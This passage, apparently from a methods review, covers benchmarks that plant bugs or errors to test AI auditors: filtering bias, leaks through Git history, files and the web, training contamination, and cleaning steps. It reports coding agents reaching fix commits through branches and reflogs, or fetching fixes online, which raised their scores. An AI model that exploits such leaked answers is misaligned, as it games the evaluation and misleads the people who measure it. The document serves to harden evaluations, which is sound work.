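| Auditor | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors by GPT 5 |
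|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

Every auditor did worse on GPT 5's errors than on Gemini's, but their ranking stayed the same, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one injector's style. The lower scores are harder to interpret because each model also filtered its own errors. When asked which errors were too easy, GPT 5 discarded 81% of those it considered and Gemini 16%. Each model then tried to find its remaining errors in the altered papers, and the team dropped the ones it found. This left 5% of GPT 5's original errors and 32% of Gemini's. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT 5 may write harder errors or may only have removed more of the easy ones.

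They also had people check 59 errors from each injector. The annotators judged 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT 5's to be valid, and saw no surface inconsistencies in the altered text. That makes crude marks of editing unlikely, but the annotators were judging validity and coherence and weren't trying to guess which passage a model had rewritten.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of auditors, 12 reviewing systems, using 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 from machine learning. Eleven of the systems ran on both fields. Each paper came in one clean and three altered copies, which made 45 altered copies per field. An altered copy usually had four errors, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content, for a total of 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

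The team's own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with code and algebra checks, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5, given long instructions, found 61.3% and 81.1%. Two smaller models that other groups trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning ones, so the effect of changing the injector can't be separated from the effect of changing the field. With the long instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 14 points on machine learning, where it was reviewing errors it had planted, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19 and GPT-5.5 gained 20. There is no obvious sign that Gemini recognised its own work, but the change of field could easily hide a small advantage.

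The clean copies also can't show whether a reviewer is detecting the edit or the error, because nobody had edited them. A reviewer that looked harder at rewritten sentences could find more planted errors without raising more false alarms on these copies. The study also measures false alarms as a share of flags rather than of papers. A panel of models and mechanical checks judged 2.8% of Skepthical's 106 flags on the clean astrophysics papers to be clearly false, and 4.0% of its 99 flags in machine learning. Skepthical raised about seven flags per "clean" paper, most of them not clearly false, so neither percentage can be used as the false-alarm rate in the earlier formula for precision.

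Knowing what to look for helped auditors in one of the study's side experiments. Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request for a review with a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each. Detection by the three single models rose by 8 to 16 points in astrophysics and by 12 to 38 points in machine learning. A human editor might reasonably give a reviewer the same checklist, but an auditor whose developers know the dataset's categories still has an advantage over one whose developers don't. Swapping injectors won't reveal that advantage if both injectors follow the same list, as they did in this study apart from one subtype of mathematical error.

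The panel credited reviews with slightly too many detections. One of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions on a single paper without seeing its verdicts and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

### What happens when a model filters out the easy bugs

The CriticGPT team and Xi and colleagues both used a model to keep easy bugs out of their datasets. This makes the test harder, but it also puts the model that did the filtering at a disadvantage.

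Suppose two auditors, A and B, each find 60% of 100 planted bugs on average. A finds half of the bugs 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and B's strengths are unrelated to A's. If the team runs A once and removes whatever it finds, about 5 bugs from the 90% group and 35 from the 30% group will remain. On a second run, A should find about 15 of these 40, or 37.5%, while B should find about 24, which is still 60%. The filter has created a gap of more than 20 points between two equally good auditors. A third auditor built on the same model as A would probably show much of the same drop.

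CriticGPT's rule is milder but has the same effect. A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of being missed at least once in three attempts. If the team applied this rule to the 100 bugs with A as the critic, A's expected recall on the bugs that remained would be about 43%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested adversarial filtering on four language-understanding datasets with 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the items, discarded the items that most of them got right, and repeated the process. They then tested separately trained versions of all the models on the remaining items. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests for all models, but the drop in performance was especially large for models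 with the same base as the filter.

The rankings also changed with the choice of filter. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%. With scores this close to chance, a few lucky answers can change the order, so some of the instability is probably noise rather than bias against particular models.

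*FLAWS* doesn't show a clear penalty of this kind. GPT 5 still ranked first on errors it had failed to find, though it led DeepSeek by 2.6 points there and by 4.7 on Gemini's errors. Gemini trailed Claude by nearly the same margin on both sets. The filter ran only once and under different conditions from the final test, which allowed ten passages and matched them more leniently. A model may also recognise its own errors more easily, which would offset the penalty. When Xi and colleagues estimated the ranking, they excluded results where a model looked for errors it had inserted. This removes the direct penalty but not any effect on related models.

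Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Phang and colleagues found that it kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. A filter will keep planted bugs that have no effect, since a good auditor ignores them. If 5 of 100 planted bugs have no effect and the filter removes 60% of the others, the share with no effect rises from 5% to about 12%. A team that filters should check the surviving bugs again and keep an unfiltered sample to see whether the ranking changes.

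## Traces in version history, files and the web

A planted bug that leaves no mark in the code is still easy to find if the auditor can get the original program. Planting a bug means changing a working program, so comparing the versions before and after the change shows where the bug is. If the host code is public, anyone can download the earlier version. Accidental bugs are less exposed, because if a programmer made the mistake when first writing a function, no correct version exists until someone fixes it.

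These traces matter mainly for auditors that can run commands or use the web. A model that receives a single file as text can't look anything up, although it may have memorized the original code during training. An agent that explores a repository with a programmer's tools has several ways to reach an older version.

### Where the original survives

Most projects use the version-control system Git, which stores their history as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved version with a date, an author and a message. If the team in the running example commits the scaling bug, an auditor can compare the newest version with the one before it:

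```
$ git diff --stat HEAD~1
 preprocess.py | 2 +-
```

The output shows which file changed and that one line replaced another. Without `--stat`, the command prints both lines. If the team doesn't commit the bug, plain `git diff` shows it as an uncommitted change. Merging the injection into an earlier commit may not hide it, because the clean version can survive under a leftover branch or tag, or in the reflog, Git's local record of the commits each branch has pointed to.

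File dates are a cruder trace. If the team downloads a repository on Monday and the injector edits one file on Tuesday, sorting the files by date puts that file at the top.

The project's existing tests can also expose the bug. Developers who run their tests usually fix a bug soon after it makes one fail, so a test that fails only because of the planted bug makes the item easier than a realistic one. Documentation can also contradict the planted line, for instance if the README states that the code computes its statistics from training rows only. As with outdated comments, this inflates the score only if it happens more often with planted bugs than with real ones.

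Many Python projects are also installed as packages, which can copy their source files into a second folder. If the team installs the package before planting the bug, the clean copy stays on the same disk as the altered file. Compiled files can also preserve the original code, and saved logs can preserve its results. The project's README or package description often contains the address of the public repository, where anyone with web access can find the original code.

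### Reviewing a change and searching a repository

A diff, the list of lines that differ between two versions, is not always a leak. Programmers normally review each other's work as diffs, and *CR-Bench-v2* follows that practice. But someone auditing a published research repository usually gets the whole project and has to work out where to look.

These tasks differ greatly in how much code the auditor must search. If a repository has 20,000 lines, one of them faulty, an auditor that reports ten lines at random would catch the bug 0.05% of the time. Given a diff of 40 new lines that includes the faulty one, the same auditor would catch it 25% of the time.

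An auditor that doesn't guess finds a bug in a repository only if it examines the faulty code closely and then recognises the fault. If s is the chance that it examines the code and u is the chance that it then recognises the fault, its recall is s × u. With s = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the auditor finds 40% of the bugs in a full search. If it can read a short diff in full, s is close to 1 and recall rises to about 80%. Both figures may be correct, but the second is a poor guide to how many bugs the auditor would find without a diff.

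The calculation assumes that u stays the same, but u may change. A diff can make a fault easier to recognise by showing what the code used to do, or harder by leaving out the distant function that makes a new line wrong.

Diffs in a dataset need to include changes besides the planted bug. If a diff contains only the bug, the clean version of the same code has an empty diff, and an auditor that flags every non-empty diff reaches 100% recall with no false alarms. The diff also shows the correct code as the removed line, so the auditor can write a convincing explanation by suggesting that the line be restored.

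A better item starts from a real commit in which a developer added, for example, 40 lines. The injector plants the bug in one of those lines, and the auditor sees the diff between the version before the commit and the altered version after it. The clean twin is the developer's original diff. Both diffs contain many ordinary changes, and the correct form of the faulty line normally appears only in the twin. Recall on such items covers only bugs in the change, so ignoring the rest of the repository doesn't lower an auditor's recall.

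### What happened when benchmarks removed the history

The clearest measurements come from coding benchmarks in the SWE-bench family. These give an agent a description of a problem and the repository from before developers solved it, then test whether the agent's changes solve the problem. Most tasks involve real bugs that the agent has to repair rather than find, so the trace is a later commit containing the developers' fix.

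Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found commits containing the tasks' fixes in the environments of a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The software that built these environments had cleaned the version history of Python projects, but for other languages it had removed only the link to the public repository. The fixes therefore remained on the disk, where agents could find them using pull-request numbers in the task descriptions.

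Zheng and colleagues then removed the later commits and compared eight models' scores before and after the removal, using the same agent software on 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. They ran each configuration only once, and 2.0 points is six tasks, so chance could explain the smallest of these drops. Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because none of the eight models improved. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of that would be about 1 in 256, ignoring ties.

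Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, made a similar comparison on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark supplies each task in a container, a packaged environment where the agent works. The original containers show the project before the fix, but an agent can sometimes still reach later versions through branches, tags and reflogs. The sanitised containers hold the same files without the later history. The table gives the share of tasks solved by each of seven models, out of the 17 tested.

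| Model | Original | Sanitised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | −14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | −3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | −0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | +0.50 |

The other ten models changed by less than two points. Because some models used the history much more than others, cleaning it changed the ranking. Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points in the original containers and trailed it by 3.1 in the sanitised ones. Qwen3-Coder Next fell from just above Opus 4.6 to seven points below it. Under the earlier shortcut formula, these drops correspond to a shortcut that exposed about 14% of the tasks to Opus 4.6 and 25% to Qwen3-Coder Next.

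Gupta and colleagues also searched the records of successful runs for commands that displayed the exact commit containing the fix. For GPT-5.4, they found such commands on 5.33% of tasks, but cleaning lowered its score by only 3.32 points. The model would presumably have solved some of those tasks anyway. For Opus 4.6, they found such commands on 4.67% of tasks, but its score fell by 6.87 points. The search would have missed other routes to the answer, such as printing the full history or opening a nearby commit that contained the same edit.

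How much a model gains also depends on its instructions. In another experiment, the team told four Qwen models to read the history of every file before editing it. Qwen3.6 27B's score in the original containers rose from 51.40% to 66.81%, although sanitising had lowered it by less than two points under the ordinary prompt. The experiment didn't test the new prompt in sanitised containers, so some of that rise may come from legitimate use of older commits. Even so, if an auditor doesn't use a trace under one prompt, that is only weak evidence that it won't under another.

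Both teams removed only what came after the task's starting version. That works for most real bugs because the fix comes later, but a planted bug would be fully exposed if the history still contained the earlier, clean version.

Even with real bugs, an older commit can contain the answer. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) describe an agent's run on bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages, with the full history deliberately left in place. The bug description mentioned that an earlier issue had come back, so the agent searched the log for that issue's number. It found a commit with the same change that the developers later used, and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to investigate a recurring bug and say a developer would do the same. Six of the 13 benchmarks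 and datasets they surveyed kept the full history uncleaned.

None of these experiments measured how much the history helps an auditor find planted bugs. The effect could be larger than it is for a repair agent, which may need an issue number to find the right commit, whereas an auditor can look up the latest change in Git. But it could be close to zero for an auditor that never looks at the history.

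### Finding the original on the web

Removing local copies doesn't help if the auditor can download another. Web access raises the same concern for errors planted in papers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI conference papers, one per copy, to test automated reviewers. They argue that a reviewer with web access could not find these errors directly, because the errors are artificial.

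No web page is likely to discuss a contradiction that a model invented for the benchmark. But the papers' source files came from a public archive, where a reviewer can look up the unaltered paper by its title and compare the two versions to find the altered passage. Teo and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but attribute it to a "deliberately adversarial system".

A reviewer could find the original version of a paper during an ordinary review, without intending to. The reviewing system that Teo and colleagues built can include a literature search, and a search for work related to a paper may well return the paper itself. The reviewer might or might not then notice the difference between the two versions.

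In another run by Le and colleagues, an agent with default settings had to repair a bug in the Go package xz. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth retrieved the developers' fix. The agent's own fix then passed both the test that reproduced the bug and the developers' test. An agent can therefore fetch an answer in the course of ordinary research, though one case is not enough to estimate how often reviewers look up originals.

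A direct test would compare each reviewer's recall with and without web access, on both public papers and similar unpublished ones. If web access raised recall by 15 points on the public papers and by 3 on the unpublished ones, the extra 12 points would probably come from finding the originals. The 3 points would be a legitimate benefit of looking things up.

### Cleaning an item

The team should finish all edits, including changes to tests and documentation, before cleaning, because later edits would leave new traces. The team can remove a test that exposes the bug, as Qi and colleagues did in *WitnessGym*, but the auditor then can't find that bug by running the existing tests. The remaining steps should follow in this order.

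After planting the bug, the team replaces the old Git history with a single commit containing the altered project. Le and colleagues do this for each buggy version in their normal set-up. Deleting only the later commits, or only the link to the public repository, would not be enough.

Removing the version history deprives a legitimate auditor of more useful information than any other step. The history can show why someone wrote an odd line, and in research code it may reveal that the researchers changed their evaluation after seeing the results. In principle, the team could keep the history and insert the bug into every past version that contains the affected line. That would take far more work, and an old commit message might still describe the correct behaviour.

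Restricting commands is easier but less reliable. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, prohibits commands such as `git log` and `git show` in its evaluations. If an agent's settings can't block these commands, the team checks the run's record and counts a success as a failure if either command appears. For planted bugs, a check limited to those two commands would miss `git diff` and would also penalise an agent that used the log for an unrelated purpose.

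The team gives every file the same modification date and resets the dates if a later step changes any file. An auditor loses little information, since files in a freshly downloaded Git repository normally show the download date rather than the date of each edit. Because some build tools use file dates to decide what to recompile, the team should then rebuild the program and confirm that the bug still has its effect.

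The team should remove any other copies of the code from before the injection, including installed packages, download caches and compiled files. It then reinstalls the package from the altered source so that the program still runs. The answer key should never be in the auditor's container.

Saved results need more care, because deleting them prevents the auditor from checking whether the code reproduces its reported numbers, a normal part of auditing research. Running the buggy code and saving the new output preserves part of this check but takes extra computing time. The numbers in the published paper would still come from the clean version, so a large discrepancy between them and the new output could still hint at the bug.

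Benchmarks should block network access rather than just turn off a web-search tool, because an agent with a command line can download files in other ways. Zheng and colleagues block all outside connections except those to the model. Le and colleagues found no benchmark in their survey that enforced a block at the network level.

The CodeArts Model Team also bars web retrieval, and accepts that its agents may be unable to open links and images in the task. Under the same block, an auditor of research code would lose access to the paper, the dataset's documentation and the manuals of the libraries the code uses. Local files can replace many of these, but someone has to check that they don't include the original code. A network block also doesn't stop a model from recalling original code it has memorised.

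Before testing an auditor, the team can check these four steps with a script that does not analyze the code. The script checks for older versions in Git, unusual file dates, duplicate source files and a working web connection. If it can locate a planted bug this way, the item needs more cleaning.

Isolation sometimes fails, so the team should read the transcript of the auditor's commands and their output to check what it reached. The team should look for comparisons with other versions, searches outside the project folder, attempts to open the public repository, and uses of the two prohibited Git commands.

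Reading transcripts doesn't put the auditor at a disadvantage, but the scoring rule might. GPT-5.4's results suggest that a model that has seen the answer might have solved the task without it. Counting every such run as a failure can therefore understate the auditor's skill, and accepting them all overstates it. If the team finds that an auditor reached the original, it can block that access and run the item again in a fresh session.

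## When the dataset or its source code enters training data

Developers train language models on much of the public code on the web, and a model can reproduce parts of that code even after the team blocks the network and deletes the Git history. If the 20 repositories in the running example were public before an auditor's training cutoff (the date at which its training data end), the auditor may have learned the original versions of the files that the team altered.

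### What a model may have seen

The most damaging leak includes both the buggy files and the answer key. The auditor can then locate each bug and explain it convincingly from memory. Keeping the files and the key out of public view prevents this, as long as scoring doesn't expose them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through web interfaces.

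If the buggy files leak without the key, the auditor gains much less. Seeing a file doesn't reveal which line is wrong, and repeated exposure to `X.mean(axis=0)` in that position could make the bug look normal. But if the clean twins also leak, or the original repositories are public, comparing them with the buggy files reveals the bugs. The team should therefore withhold the buggy files even after removing every label.

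A model may also have seen thousands of other bugs from the same injector but none of the 100 in the test. It can then learn which edits the injector makes most often, where it puts them and which comments come with them. Withholding the 100 test bugs doesn't prevent this. The team would need an injector whose output nobody has published, or a second injector for comparison.

Finally, the training data may contain only the clean host code. This kind of leakage is specific to planted bugs. Even if the team keeps the dataset entirely private, an auditor that has memorized the original code could detect the changed line. The team can rule this out only by using host code that the auditor wasn't trained on.

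### Remembering the original

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprise at a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The average surprise over a passage, or negative log-likelihood, is a common measure of how familiar the passage is to the model.

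The scaling bug replaces `X_train` with `X`. If each name is one token, a model that has never seen the repository might give `X` a probability of 0.2 at that point, for a surprise of 1.6. A model that has memorised the file might give it 0.001, for a surprise of 6.9. The second model then has a strong signal of where the bug is, and this signal doesn't require any understanding of why test data should stay out of training. The model may still derive a correct explanation once it has the location.

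Real bugs are less exposed here, as they are in version history, because the training data may include the buggy version, the fixed version or both, whereas for a planted bug the public copy is always the correct one.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this situation. They took 16,899 one-line bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects and searched for both versions in Stack v2, a public collection of code. For 67% of the pairs, the collection contained neither version. They then tested models trained on that collection, the largest with 15 billion parameters. When the models continued the code from just before the bug, they wrote the buggy line far more often than the fix. Training on the buggy version made this more frequent, while training on the fix raised the rate of correct lines only slightly.

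Planted bugs in public code resemble the pairs for which only the fix was in the training data, so the slight improvement on those pairs suggests that memory of the correct line is weak. This evidence is limited, though. The auditor in a planted-bug test sees the wrong line and only has to notice it, which may take less memorisation than writing the correct line unaided. Larger models also tend to memorise more. The search also used short windows of text, so a match could come partly from surrounding code that both versions share.

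Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two lines. By two of their measures, the models favoured the fix whichever version they had seen. A model can therefore give a planted bug a low probability just because the bug is bad code, so a low probability alone doesn't prove that the model has memorised the original.

Memory of the original file could also make an auditor miss the bug. A model that knows the file well might read the altered line as if it still contained `X_train`, and then report that the code correctly computes its statistics from training rows only. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that familiar text can bias a model's output towards it. When models completed bug-prone code, 27.84% of the bugs GPT-4o wrote were identical to the historical ones, against 3.30% for Gemma-7B. But those models were writing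 missing code, so they had no altered line to overlook.

The team can look for this effect by asking the auditor to copy out the function before reviewing it. If the auditor writes `X_train` where the file has `X`, the change might come from memory of this file or from a general tendency to write correct scaling code. To distinguish the two, the team would need to run the same test on unpublished repositories.

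None of these experiments settles whether knowing the clean code helps or hinders an auditor. It could help a model find some bugs and hinder it on others.

### SWE-smith and the supply of injected bugs

Injected bugs used to be scarce, so a model was unlikely to have trained on bugs from a particular injector. Yang and colleagues greatly increased the supply with *SWE-smith*, planting 50,137 bugs in 128 Python repositories, including 2,277 in the data-analysis library pandas. The whole collection cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours.

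The largest share of the dataset's bugs, 17,887, came from asking a language model to add mistakes to a function. Another 15,641 came from mechanical edits such as changing an operator or removing a condition. Others came from having a model rewrite functions from their headers and descriptions, having it undo developers' past changes, and combining several bugs into one item.

The team built the dataset to train models. They recorded successful repairs, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used 5,016 of these records to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to repair, rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. Yang and colleagues had excluded the 12 repositories in SWE-bench from their collection, so the model could not have gained by practising on the code that contains the test's bugs.

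By default, nothing stops a planted-bug test's dataset or source code from entering an auditor's training data. If an auditor has trained on SWE-smith and the test swaps operators in pandas, the auditor has already trained on both that kind of bug and the pandas code. Repairing a planted bug usually means restoring the original line, so training on successful repairs also teaches the auditor what the clean code looks like. SWE-smith is public, so a developer who collects public code for training could include it without intending to train an auditor.

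### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types according to which remedies fail against each. Their main claim is that a private test set deals with only one of them. In direct contamination, the training data contain the test items themselves, in any form. In derivative contamination, the training data contain the items' source material. Temporal contamination occurs when a model has information about a later event that reveals the answer. In distributional contamination, the items are new, but the model has trained on so many similar ones that it can answer without the reasoning they are meant to test. Acquired contamination occurs when a model finds answers during the evaluation, for instance in a Git history.

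The table applies these types to the running example.

| Type | In the running example | Remedy that fails | Remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The 100 buggy files are in the training data | | Withholding the files |
| Derivative | The 20 original repositories are in the training data | Withholding the files | Choosing host code by where it came from and who could see it |
| Temporal | A maintainer later fixes a natural bug in a clean twin, and the model learns of the fix | Checking the origin of the host code | Using only code for which no such fix existed at the cutoff |
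| Distributional | The model has trained on thousands of similar planted bugs | Making new items after the cutoff | Varying the form of the items while keeping the skill they test |
| Acquired | The auditor downloads an original repository | All of the above | Isolating the auditor and reading its transcripts |

The temporal type hardly applies to the planted bugs, because no event outside the dataset reveals them. But it can affect the false-alarm rate through natural bugs in the clean twins.

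For derivative contamination, Angulo and colleagues also recommend items whose answer is not in any single source, so that the model has to combine several. A planted bug already meets that condition, because the original repository contains no information about the bug. This offers no protection, because an auditor that remembers the original file can find the bug by comparing it with the altered file supplied in the task.

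For the distributional type, they also suggest publishing the procedure that generates the items so that anyone can make new ones. This too works less well for planted bugs, because new items from the same injector have the same patterns and marks as the old ones, and a published injector lets developers produce as much matching training data as they like.

Angulo and colleagues studied how often evaluators report such problems. They had two outside coders examine one evaluation in each of 41 documents: 12 reports by developers on their own models, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents that remained after exclusions, only 13% fully disclosed the elicitation budget, meaning the software around the model and details such as how many attempts it had. None addressed all five types of contamination. Only 11% mentioned derivative contamination, the type that covers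 clean host code, and none addressed it fully.

The coders often disagreed. The study measures agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the eight things they recorded, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder who went through five documents twice matched their own earlier codes at 0.84.

Low kappa undermines some of the findings more than others. For derivative contamination, kappa was 0.00 even though the coders agreed on 79% of the documents, because nearly every code was "absent" and kappa drops sharply when the codes vary so little. A member of the study team settled the disputes, but the result would have been 0% however they were settled. The 5% figure for acquired contamination is much less secure, because it could have been anything from 0% to 45% depending on how the disputes went.

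### Markers, text overlap and training cutoffs

If dataset makers put a marker such as a canary string in every file, model developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data. If a model can later complete the string, it has almost certainly seen at least one file that contained it. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the dataset, either from copies without the marker or without memorising the string. Markers also don't help with host code that was public before the dataset makers chose it.

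Searching the training data for the items would be more direct, but outsiders can rarely do it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that only two of the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard in October 2025 had open training data. Simple searches also miss paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level, even though checks for shared text missed the reworded questions.

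If a team plants a bug by changing one line of a 400-line public file, the other 399 lines will still match the original. An overlap search will then report the file as leaked even if nobody outside the team has seen it. To tell a leaked dataset from public host code, the team has to search for a passage that includes the altered line.

A team without access to the training data can compare a model's output with the original. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools, measures how much of an agent's code exactly matches the original project in runs of at least 25 consecutive tokens. It also has a second model search the transcripts for several non-obvious details of the original. The paper treats both checks as rough signals, because an agent can use what it remembers without copying it word for word. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language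 Models* (2026) addresses that gap by running the generated code to check whether it behaves like the training code. A version that needs fewer resources, in which a language model judges the similarity, caught 68% of the cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. If the model is relying on memory, it should do better on the older ones. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) makes this comparison using publicly reported security flaws in Java. It reports F1, which combines precision and recall, for eight models on a sample of 200 methods, and then on only those methods whose flaws became public after each model's cutoff.

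| Model | All items | After cutoff only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.302 | 0.286 |

Of the other four models, three scored higher on the newer items and one stayed the same, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had memorised the older items. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of the strongest models improved, but their figures show no improvement for DeepSeek-v3. They suggest that the older items may be harder. That is possible, and it shows a weakness of the method, since a change in difficulty over time can hide or imitate the effect of memorisation. The samples were also small. If the 200 methods were representative of the full test set, only about 80 of them came after Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff.

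For planted bugs, the date to compare with a model's training cutoff is when the host code became public. A dataset released last week may use repositories that are in every current model's training data. Model developers also report these cutoffs themselves, and outsiders can't verify them.

### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

The team can also try to keep an auditor from relying on memorized code by changing a program's text but not its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or reordering functions. An auditor that finds the bug by analysing the code should still succeed, while one that compares the file with a memorized original should struggle.

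Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted simple one-line faults, such as swapped operators and loops that stop one step early, in 1,307 public Java and Python programs. They gave ten models a description of what each program should do and asked them to name the faulty line. Whenever a model succeeded, they rewrote the program, left the fault in place and asked again. The experiment included 750,013 tasks. After the rewrites, the models missed the same fault in 78% of cases.

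Haroon and colleagues present freshly planted faults as a way to avoid contamination. This protects the faults but not the programs, which come from public datasets. They recognise that a model might compare a program with a version from its training data, and offer the rewrites as a check against this. But the 78% can't be read as the share of faults that the models found from memory.

The rewrites made the task harder in other ways. Accuracy was 29.0% with misleading variable names, 25.6% with misleading comments and 20.4% with dead code (code that never has any effect). Any of these could confuse a reader who had never seen the program. Reordering the functions adds nothing misleading and still lowered accuracy by 83%, but it also moves the fault, and the models' success depended heavily on where the fault was. Of the faults they located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the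 program and 6% in the last.

The figure also covers only faults that a model had just found. If a model's answers vary between attempts, it would miss some of these on a second try even if the program hadn't changed. The study includes no unpublished programs for comparison, which might have shown a similar drop.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, found that different rewrites can have opposite effects on accuracy. They asked nine models to predict the output of short Python programs. Replacing a variable's name with random letters raised the accuracy of most models, including GPT-5.2 by 1.5 points, but lowered that of Gemini 3 by 31.9 points. Unrolling a loop, which means writing out its last steps separately, lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 68.1 points and Gemini 3 by 70.4, leaving them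 almost level at 29.0% and 29.6%. Such similar scores would also result if only about 30% of the programs had a loop suitable for unrolling and the rest counted as failures, so the size of these drops deserves some caution.

A more informative experiment checks whether rewriting reduces performance most on the code most familiar to the model. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had seven models repair real Java bugs before and after rewriting the code. They used rewrites that people had rated as natural and avoided misleading ones. On Defects4J, an old and widely copied collection, success fell by between 4.1% (GPT-4o) and 15.98% (Llama 3.1). The drops correlated strongly with the model's familiarity with the original code, as measured by negative log-likelihood. They were smaller on GitBug-Java,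 a collection of newer bugs.

This is better evidence of memory than a drop alone, though it has gaps. Code can be familiar because it is conventional, and rewriting may just make it less so. De Koning and colleagues say the GitBug-Java bugs postdate the models' training cutoffs, but the bugs date from January to October 2023, and Szolnoki and Antal list GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023. The experiment also uses real bugs rather than planted ones, and a model may remember their fixes.

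Rewriting the host code before planting the bugs is still a sensible precaution for the team in the running example. The team should rewrite the clean twins in the same way, so that the rewrite doesn't reveal which versions contain bugs. It can't assume that the rewrite stops a model from recognizing the code, since the model may have learned what a function computes as well as how its text looks.

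### The same bugs in public and unpublished code

Suppose the team finds 20 unpublished repositories similar in size and subject to its 20 public ones. The same injector plants 100 bugs in each group, with the same mix of types. The auditor, which has no network access, finds 58 bugs in the public code and 46 in the unpublished code.

If the gap is entirely due to memory, the true recall is 0.46 and the shortcut formula gives

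a = (0.58 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.22,

so memory exposed about 22% of the public bugs. But the difference of 12 points has a standard error of about 7, even if the bugs are independent, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 26 points. Narrowing that to 5 points either side would take about 760 bugs in each group.

Even a precisely measured gap could have other causes. Public repositories tend to have clearer names, more documentation and more conventional code than scripts a laboratory wrote for its own use. The auditor may have learned the public projects' libraries and methods from tutorials and papers, which is ordinary expertise and should not count against it. If the injector is a language model, it may also have been trained on the public code and so plant different bugs there, even with the same instructions.

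An older auditor whose training cutoff came before the public repositories appeared can help separate these explanations. Suppose it finds 41% of the public bugs and 33% of the unpublished ones. It can't have memorised either group, so its 8-point gap must come from chance or from differences in the code and the bugs. If those differences affect the newer auditor equally, memory accounts for only 4 points of its 12-point gap. That assumption is questionable, because a stronger auditor may cope better with messy code.

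Researchers could avoid the problem by training two copies of an open model on data that differ only in whether they include the clean host code, then having both review the same planted bugs several times. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compares exposed and unexposed models in this way, but for writing code. A bug-finding version of the experiment should report the result for each bug as well as the average. On a set of 100 bugs, if memory helped the exposed model find 15 and made it overlook 9 others, its recall would rise by only 6 points, even though exposure had changed the results for 24 bugs.

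## Auditors trained on injected bugs

Injected bugs can end up in a model's training data by accident, but developers also add them deliberately because labelled natural bugs are scarce. Suppose the team in the running example uses its injector to plant 10,000 more bugs in other repositories, trains a critic on them and then tests it on the original 100. Even though the critic has never seen the test files, it can learn patterns typical of the injector's bugs, as it could from accidental exposure.

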